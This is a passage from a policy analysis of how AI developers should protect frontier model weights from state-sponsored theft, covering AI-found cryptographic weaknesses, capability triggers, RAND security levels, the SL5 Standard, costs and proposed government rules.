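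An asymptotic advantage may have no practical use. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack takes 2^*n* steps on a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 10^300 × 2^(*n*/2). The new attack is faster only when *n* exceeds about 2,000, and at *n* = 256 it is vastly slower. Anthropic reported that its method is likewise much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use, and that its attempts to turn the method into a practical threat had failed.

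The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 researchers, reached a similar conclusion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. No existing quantum computer can perform nearly that many. Anthropic nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in a slower, unstructured kind. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and that nobody knows whether improvements could ever make it practical against the actual standards.

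The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its most sensitive networks, disclosed the second set on Wednesday 2 December. NSA (2026) wrote in a press release that frontier companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use. It called these findings, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately, and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

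The NSA issued a calmer joint statement the same day with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian infrastructure, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's cybersecurity office. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote its assessment that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies reached this view with the companies. The agencies also expect criminals and American adversaries to gain similar capabilities eventually.

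The two statements are compatible. A weakness that takes years to exploit is not an immediate threat, but it matters a great deal to anyone whose information must stay secret for decades. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam made this point in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, describing the statements as "answering different questions".

Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official as saying that the NSA's warning did not concern Anthropic's published papers. The NSA's technical advice supports this account. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* notes that the agency's required standards include the strongest settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two schemes Anthropic had studied.

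| | Anthropic's papers | Discoveries behind the NSA warning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | AI companies that the government has not named |
| Encryption concerned | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some systems in current use, not named |
| Stated danger | None in practice at today's key sizes | Significant, but not immediate and widespread |
| Method public? | Yes | No |

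The government has not disclosed which algorithms are affected, which models took part, how much of the work people did, or what an attack would cost. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed only that he had been briefed and considered the matter serious, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

Some unconfirmed reports go further. Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI and Anthropic had found ways to break two widely used elliptic curves much sooner than expected. Elliptic curves are the mathematical basis of most secure web connections. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, drew a similar conclusion from the details of the NSA's advice, but neither account is official. The experts Geller (2026)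 consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

### Would a general measure have flagged this value?

A method for reading other countries' communications would be among the most valuable things an intelligence service could steal. The service already has the intercepted messages and the analysts to read them, so the method would need very little diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest here. But the public statements do not establish that any model has produced such a method. The December findings therefore show what kind of value a model might have without establishing how much any particular model has.

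Several general triggers would probably have covered the models involved, though for other reasons. A threshold of 10^26 operations may well cover every leading company's largest models, although nobody outside those companies can confirm this. An eight-hour threshold on METR's scale, used as the signal to start building security, would have been reached in February 2026, about ten months before the NSA's warning. Three weeks before the warning, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, which would have left too little time to build anything. Nobody has confirmed that Anthropic was among the companies that made the disclosures.

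Composite indices would have done worse. Anthropic's published results came from unreleased models, which have no public scores. Even an accurate score would not have shown that the model was unusually good at breaking codes. It might have shown that the model was the best so far, but that is true of a new model every few months.

A cyberattack trigger might have missed the discoveries too. AISI's range tests whether a model can break into a network, whereas finding a weakness in an encryption scheme is closer to research mathematics. A developer could include cryptanalysis in its cyber tests, and after December it should. But it would be adding that test after the discoveries were made, and the next valuable skill may also be missing from its tests.

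Guarding a model's weights may not be enough, because its findings also need protection. Once a model has found a new attack, someone can describe it in a few pages, and a thief who takes those pages can use the attack without the model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that the companies' discoveries may be vulnerable to theft. Stolen weights are still more useful in one respect, because the thief could use them to look for further weaknesses. Philip Reiner, who leads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies should secure their models "like the national security assets they've become".

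### One factor behind many scores

Benchmark results indicate that a model's capabilities are strongly related. If they were unrelated, a security team could learn almost nothing about any particular danger from a general score. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a statistical method to look for a few underlying dimensions in a large table of results, and found that a single dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between models. A model that did well on one standard test usually did well on the rest.

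That is a serious reply to the claim that one number can't describe a model, but a general factor that explains 80 per cent of the variance still leaves larger prediction errors than one might expect. Suppose models' cyberattack scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a general factor explains 80 per cent of the variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 20, or about 9 points. Roughly one model in 40 would then score at least 18 points higher at cyberattack than its general ability predicts.

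The figure also depends on comparing weak models with strong ones, whereas a security team has to judge a handful of leading models of similar general ability. If the variance in general ability among those models is a tenth of what it is across all models, and the variance from their individual strengths and weaknesses is unchanged, the general factor explains only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 29 per cent, of the total. A general score is therefore good at separating this year's models from those of three years ago, but much worse at showing which of this year's models is best at codebreaking.

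Epoch AI found that, after general capability, the second main dimension of variation in its benchmark data separated Anthropic's models from the others. Relative to their general capability, Anthropic's models were strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. The mathematics result dates from 2025, and Anthropic's cryptographic work suggests that this weakness may not have lasted, so a developer can't assume that a model's successor will have the same gaps.

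All of this evidence comes from tests that are easy to score. Nobody has shown that the same factor predicts how well a model would plan a military campaign or run an intelligence operation.

### Research ability in an uneven model

Defenders of the research threshold can accept that profiles are uneven and argue that ability in AI research matters more than ability in other domains. A model that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could help a thief build a successor without those weaknesses. In the five-domain example, a model that scores 92 in AI research and 52 elsewhere might be worth more to a state with enough chips than a model that scores 70 in every domain, although its average is 10 points lower.

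The argument works only if the model is good at most of what research requires, and a model's abilities are uneven within research too. People at the leading laboratories still choose what to work on. A state that stole the model would need its own people to make those choices, and it might have few who can. This unevenness therefore delays the point at which a stolen model could improve itself, though a state with a few good research leaders could still gain a lot from the model.

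### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

Anthropic applied the safeguards whenever it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Under this approach, the safeguards apply if evaluators can't show that a model is safe, even if they haven't shown that it is dangerous.

Whether this is sensible depends on how the cost of the protection, *C*, compares with *L*, the expected loss it would prevent if the model is past the threshold. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the model is past the threshold exceeds *C*/*L*. If the loss is ten times the cost, the probability must be above 10 per cent, and if the loss is only twice the cost, it must be above 50 per cent.

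Anthropic found the cost reasonable for ASL-3 and has had those safeguards in place since May 2025, but it warned that this might not hold at higher levels. SL5 would change how every researcher works, so *C* is much larger, and nobody has a good estimate of *L*. A developer that can't rule out a capability in one model probably can't rule it out in later, stronger models either, so the precaution soon applies to every new model. That may be the right result for weight security, but the developer should then budget for permanent protection instead of treating each case as a temporary doubt.

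### Domain-specific triggers beside a general one

The most practical reply is to use both general and single-domain triggers and act on whichever is met first. In the five-domain example, a rule that applies at an average of 60 or at 80 in any one domain covers both models, and the security team can tell which of the two it has by which threshold was met. OpenAI's framework already works partly this way. In September 2026, the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity without needing to decide whether it was generally intelligent.

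Each extra trigger raises the chance of a false alarm. If five domain tests each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. A developer could respond to a single alarm with further tests and provisional protection, and impose full SL5 working conditions only if a second source of evidence supports the result.

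A list of domains also can't include a skill that nobody has thought of, which is why a general trigger is useful. The more capable a model is overall, the more likely it is to have a valuable ability that its developer has not tested. That justifies a minimum level of security for every model near the frontier. Domain tests can justify more security than this minimum, but not less.

The objection that capabilities are uneven succeeds against a rule that uses a single average score to decide both which attackers to defend against and by when. It is much weaker against a general measure that sets only a minimum level of security, because that minimum doesn't depend on knowing which skill a thief wants. If skills develop unevenly, the first one worth a state's best effort to steal will probably arrive before the average suggests. Developers therefore have no reason to wait, and the general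 threshold should be lower than it would be for a model that improved evenly.

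## From a tripped trigger to security requirements

A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold still has to choose which attacker to plan for, how early to start building protections, and whether to install a fixed list of them or argue that theft is unlikely. Someone then has to judge whether the result is good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists capability thresholds and weight security among their shared elements. The leading companies' policies leave nearly all the decisions that follow a crossed threshold to the company itself.

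### Choosing the attacker

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state will spend on one theft, so choosing between them means guessing what the weights are worth to that state. Suppose a top-priority operation costs $1 billion and has a one-in-five chance of getting past the developer's defences. On average, the state gains if the weights are worth more than $5 billion to it. If better security cuts the chance of success to one in fifty, that threshold rises to $50 billion. Staff may be a tighter limit than money, because even a leading intelligence service presumably has few teams that can mount such an operation, and those teams have other targets.

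Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) exempts attackers bound by a credible safety regime, which makes the choice of attackers to defend against depend on politics as well as on the model. No such regime binds the United States and China today, so for an American company the rule covers China's intelligence services. Anthropic also recommends protection against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. The two threats overlap, since a state can bribe or blackmail an employee instead of attacking the network.

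### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues plan for the attacker in RAND's definition of SL5, equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They focus mainly on protecting a laboratory close to automating its own research. They argue that by then, a model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers.

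The draft concentrates on security measures that take years to put in place and leaves most ordinary ones for later versions. One of these long-term measures is a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work directly with the protected weights. Each enclave sits in a single facility and runs only code the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails. AI systems can still run research experiments, but in confined environments outside the enclaves.

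The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, shielded to block radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. Wireless devices are forbidden, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

Chips may take the longest. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because they depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and commercial designs generally don't account for physical attack. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer has to negotiate for them long before it needs them.

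The Standard protects "covered models", meaning models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". It sets no threshold itself, so a developer could adopt the whole document and never designate a model. The developer's chief security officer, or a site security manager, also replaces the government official who would approve a secure facility. This is understandable in a voluntary standard from a group with no legal powers, but it means the same company decides which models need SL5 and whether its building provides it.

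### Lists of measures or arguments that theft is unlikely

The SL5 Standard is mostly a list of security requirements. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, by adding requirements or filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank. Developers can use the list to decide what to buy, and auditors can use it to decide what to check. Some requirements still depend on the developer's judgement. For example, two people must approve certain sensitive commands, but the developer defines which commands those are.

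In February 2026, Anthropic moved from fixed standards to recommending that developers make "a strong argument" that theft will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It reasoned that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be sufficient. Developers can update an argument as soon as a new method of attack appears, without waiting for a new edition of a list. A company that satisfies every item on a list can also remain vulnerable to theft by a route the list omits.

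A regulator that asks a developer to argue that theft of the weights is unlikely should specify the number of attacks, the period and the acceptable chance of loss, because "unlikely" alone is too vague. Suppose four state operations a year target a developer, and each has a 3 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11 per cent, in the first year, and 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31 per cent, over three years. The developer could describe the same defences as stopping 97 per cent of attacks or as leaving a 31 per cent chance of losing the weights within three years.

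Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which arguments are adequate. Without that oversight, each developer decides whether its own argument is adequate.

Arguments also come too late to guide construction. A reviewer can judge the defences of a finished system, but a developer ordering chips for delivery in two years needs to know now which features they must have. Lists are therefore better suited to guiding work that takes years, with an argument used for the final decision to put a particular model into the finished facility. Because the Standard focuses narrowly on items that take a long time to put in place, it is more useful for guiding that work than a complete catalogue would be.

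### When building has to start

The formula given earlier, *V* / 2^(*L*/*d*), gives the time horizon at which a developer must start building. Suppose SL5 takes 24 months to build (*L*), and the developer wants it ready when models reach a 50 per cent time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours (*V*). If horizons double every four months (*d*), they double six times during construction, so the developer must start when the horizon is 167/64, or about 2.6 hours.

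The next table repeats the calculation for the other doubling times that METR and others have reported. For each starting point on METR's scale, it also lists a model that had already reached it.

| Doubling time | Horizon at which building must start | Model that had reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 34 minutes | o1, December 2024 (40 minutes) |
| 3.6 months | 1 hour 39 minutes | GPT-5, August 2025 (about 3 hours) |
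| 4 months | 2 hours 37 minutes | GPT-5, August 2025 (about 3 hours) |
| 7 months | 15 hours 30 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 (at least 16 hours) |

Every starting date has already passed. A developer that begins in December 2026 will finish in December 2028. If its models start from Astra's September 2026 horizon of about 40 hours, and horizons double every seven months, they will by then be able to complete tasks of about 580 hours, or three and a half months of work. If horizons double every four months, they will reach about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of work.

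The starting point for building the security depends heavily on setting the bar at one month of work. If a model becomes worth a state's best effort to steal only when it can do a year's work (2,000 hours), building must start when models can do tasks of about 7 hours if the doubling time is 89 days, 31 hours if it is four months, and 186 hours if it is seven months. No model has yet reached 186 hours on a reliable measurement. A developer could therefore justify waiting until about the end of 2027, but only by assuming both the seven-month doubling time and the one-year bar.

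The Task Force separates building SL5 from using it. It wants laboratories to finish the slow work by 2028 or 2029, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the project, gives three to six months in its project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. With a six-month delay, a developer that wants SL5 in place by the one-month horizon would have to decide at about 40 hours if horizons double every 89 days, 59 hours if they double every four months, and 92 hours if they double every seven months. These figures are much closer to the horizon that justifies the security, so the decision to impose the daily burden on researchers can rest on better evidence than the decision to build.

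No finished SL5 facility is available yet for developers to use. The Institute for Security and Technology expected that, on the default path, SL5 would arrive only after automated AI research had crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold supports that forecast. Even if the Task Force meets its target, the most valuable models of the next year or two will have to rely on weaker protection.

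### What happened when OpenAI's threshold tripped

One trigger tripped in September 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest category in its Preparedness Framework. The trigger was specific to one domain, but it raised the same question as a general one about what the developer must do next to protect the weights.

The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models and instead required OpenAI to halt development until it had done so. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the writing of RAND's 2024 report, had already criticised the framework for similar vagueness, objecting that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

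A rule to halt until a standard exists gives the company a strong reason to write one, but also a reason to write one it can meet quickly. OpenAI had a nearly finished model when it had to decide what Critical security meant. It could have set that standard in 2025, when it didn't yet know which projects the standard would hold back.

As a precaution, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August, and the safeguards it published in November mainly restrict what its models can do. As for the weights, Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* reports that OpenAI calls protecting its models a core priority and says it uses several layers of defence, including AI. That description does not specify whether the layers are independent, as SL4 requires, or which attackers they are meant to stop.

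### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The FT relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Reuters' account in Daily Sabah. Assessors can also disagree about how to apply RAND's levels, so "just below" may reflect the assessor's judgement as much as the companies' defences.

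Two named sources make the report more credible. One is Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their systems. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

The other is Anthropic. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. Because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes some insiders, the company could meet it in full and still fall short of RAND's SL3.

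The table compares these assessments with what the companies' own policies call for.

| Company | Threshold met | Security its policy calls for | Reported security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research automation, November 2026 | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | At or just below SL3 |
| OpenAI | Critical for cybersecurity, September 2026 | A Critical standard that the 2025 framework left undefined | At or just below SL3 |

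Moving up one level, from SL3 to SL4, means defending against an attacker with ten times the people and money, as well as a state's infrastructure. The attacker in the SL5 Standard has a thousand times the budget of the one at SL3.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared that their models crossed important thresholds. Neither appears to have broken a promise, because neither company's policy required a specific level of protection against states by a specific date. Anthropic had stopped promising state-grade security in February, nine months before it met its threshold, and OpenAI's framework did not specify a security level.

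### What higher security costs

To get beyond SL3, companies would have to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and limit employees' access. Rosen told the Financial Times that changes like these would slow development and have real economic costs, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

The SL5 Standard would slow research by requiring code to be tested and signed before it runs on the model. Researchers can now try an idea by changing a few lines of code and running them. If testing and signing took a day and a researcher normally tried five versions before one worked, an afternoon's experiment would take a working week. The Standard reduces these delays by letting people and AI systems work more freely outside the enclaves, but studying a model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights, so it has to happen inside.

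Under SL5, training across several sites may become impossible. Leading developers want to combine distant data centres because no single one has enough power, and the sites must exchange large amounts of data during training. At the limit of 50 gigabytes a month that RAND suggests for SL5, sending one copy of a two-terabyte model would take 40 months. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative and ask for better ones. This requirement would be much more expensive for a developer that has already planned its next data centres around distributed training than for one that hasn't chosen its sites.

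Staff would also lose some privacy. The Standard divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with more thorough vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Staff at the highest level would also accept restrictions on their work after leaving the company. AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so if only one laboratory adopts these rules, it risks losing people to its competitors. Those who leave could take valuable methods with them, so rules that protect the laboratory's weights may expose its know-how.

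### Whether companies can do it alone

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies have no excuse for their current defences. She told the Financial Times that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen agrees that the defences are too weak but argues that the companies need more from the US government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Anthropic told the newspaper that the problem was a matter of national security that required companies and governments to work together.

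Much of this disagreement arises because people mean different security levels. Companies don't need secret intelligence to reach SL3, which involves measures such as limiting who can access the weights and watching for disloyal employees. Banks and defence contractors already use similar measures. Neuberger is therefore right about the gap between current practice and SL3, and probably about part of the work for SL4.

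Rosen's case is stronger at higher security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that some of the strictest measures for protecting research know-how might not be achievable without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests that companies may need advice and support from intelligence agencies to protect weights at the highest end of SL4 and SL5. Vetting is the clearest example, because a company can interview an applicant's former colleagues but can't search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts with a foreign service. The SL5 Standard presents its vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but leaves open whether it is good enough.

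Some obstacles would remain even with government help. Thiergart has warned that ordinary security clearances take too long for the AI industry, so giving every researcher one could slow hiring for months. Agencies may also hesitate to share the defensive techniques that would help most. Nevo notes that the US government has judged some technology for making hardware tamper-resistant too sensitive to share.

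### A government programme to build SL5

Nevo proposes that the government should pay for much of the work. He argues that companies will spend too little on security on their own, because a theft or act of sabotage can harm the whole country while costing the company relatively little, and because a company that invests heavily may fall behind rivals that do not. Both reasons apply even when a company's executives take the threat seriously.

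He proposes a national sprint of a few years, coordinated by the White House. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them. The pilots would test the technology, train staff and serve government customers. They could also provide emergency protection for models whose importance became clear only after training. This would help with the present gap, because a pilot can be ready long before a full-scale training centre.

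The full-scale facilities would come next, and Nevo estimates that they would need tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using the methods of a real foreign intelligence service, including unknown software flaws and physical break-ins. These exercises could provide evidence that neither a list nor a written argument can, since an experienced attacker may need only a week to find a weakness that even a strong argument leaves out.

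Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without yet requiring anyone to use it. He argues that building the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. This answers much of the industry's objection, although the sprint would compete with laboratories for scarce security engineers and data-centre sites. Someone would also still have to set the trigger, the point at which a model becomes important enough to move into the facility.

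### Proposals for government to set the levels

Several recent proposals would give that decision to public officials. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 plan with no named author, compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, for which the government defines hazard categories and the safeguards each requires. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories and several other agencies would publish a similar scale for AI within six months. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would work inside the leading companies and check whether each model's safeguards protected it from theft and misuse.

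The examiners would review safeguards at a good time, while the company was still building the model. However, the scale's levels would cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, not broad economic or military value. A model that could save a rival state years of research might receive a low rating if it was poor at designing weapons and easy to control. A fourth category could cover this strategic value, although agencies would find it much harder to define than a biosafety level.

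Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 plan has the same omission and checks compliance later. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and that independent auditors would check compliance before a developer released a covered model. That is late for weight security, because the weights would already have spent months on the company's servers.

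The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, relies more on arguments than on fixed levels. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, each very large developer would have to hire an independent organisation to assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A new under secretary of commerce would license these organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

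This would supply the outside judge that Anthropic's approach lacks. But developers would choose and presumably pay their own assessors, which gives an assessor a reason to be lenient, and the under secretary would have to use the power to withdraw licences. The bill's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, are small compared with the cost of SL5. Even if a penalty of that size applied to weak security, a single violation would take more than 27 years to cost a company $10 billion. The power to stop development would matter far more, so officials might rarely use it.

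Defence legislation relies on the government's power as a customer. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security standards for AI systems that it buys or uses, and the NSA to prepare guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft. Procurement rules can be imposed quickly because no company has a right to a contract. They have little effect on developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon, or on internal research models that developers never offer for sale.

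Outside Congress, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Their position follows from the case for protecting broad value, because a company should not be the one to decide how much protection is enough when a theft would mainly harm the country.

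None of these bills and plans sets a required RAND level for any company. In September, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as internal and external safety audits. Democrats will control Congress next year and may find some Republican support for binding rules. But Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, so a law requiring expensive security would be hard to enact.

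### Paying for security in stages

An early trigger may lead a company to spend billions on protection that turns out to be unnecessary. The trend in time horizons could slow, open-weight models could catch up, or states could be less interested in theft than feared. These are good reasons not to commit all the money at once, but most of them don't apply to the first and cheapest steps.

Suppose a full SL5 programme costs $30 billion, including $1.5 billion for a first stage that covers chip design, site plans, staff vetting and a pilot facility. If there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will need SL5, committing the full amount now wastes $10 billion on average. Committing only the first stage reduces the average waste to $0.5 billion and lets the company or government look at another year of evidence before spending the rest.

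Doing the stages in sequence saves money but takes longer. If it lengthens the programme from 24 months to 30, and time horizons double every four months, models will be able to do tasks nearly three times as long when the facility opens as they could at month 24. A sensible plan therefore starts every slow item immediately, including those needed only for the last stage, and delays the expensive items that can be finished quickly. If the trigger turns out to be a false alarm, a data centre with shielded walls and better chips can still do ordinary work, so only the additional cost of those features is wasted.

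The next table sketches one possible schedule. The trigger values are illustrative.

| Stage | Trigger | What the developer must do | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A training run above 10^26 FLOP, or a time horizon of 8 hours | Operate at SL3; begin chip negotiations, site design and staff vetting | Salaries and design work |
| Build | A time horizon of 40 hours | Operate at SL4; open a pilot facility; construct an SL5 site | Shielding, special chips and other extras |
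| Activate | Outside examiners cannot rule out that the model meets the research threshold | Move the best models to SL5 | Slower research until the developer relaxes the rules |

Each row relies on the kind of evidence available at that point. Compute and time horizons are rough measures, but they are available early, and a mistake at the first stage has minor consequences. The last stage imposes the heaviest burden, so people outside the company should examine the particular model more closely. The schedule should also let a model leave SL5 once anyone can download an equally good one.

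On this schedule, the leading American developers should already be building the required security. In September 2026, METR put Astra's time horizon at about a working week, and Anthropic says it has met its research threshold. If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have either not finished the first-stage SL3 work or only just finished it.
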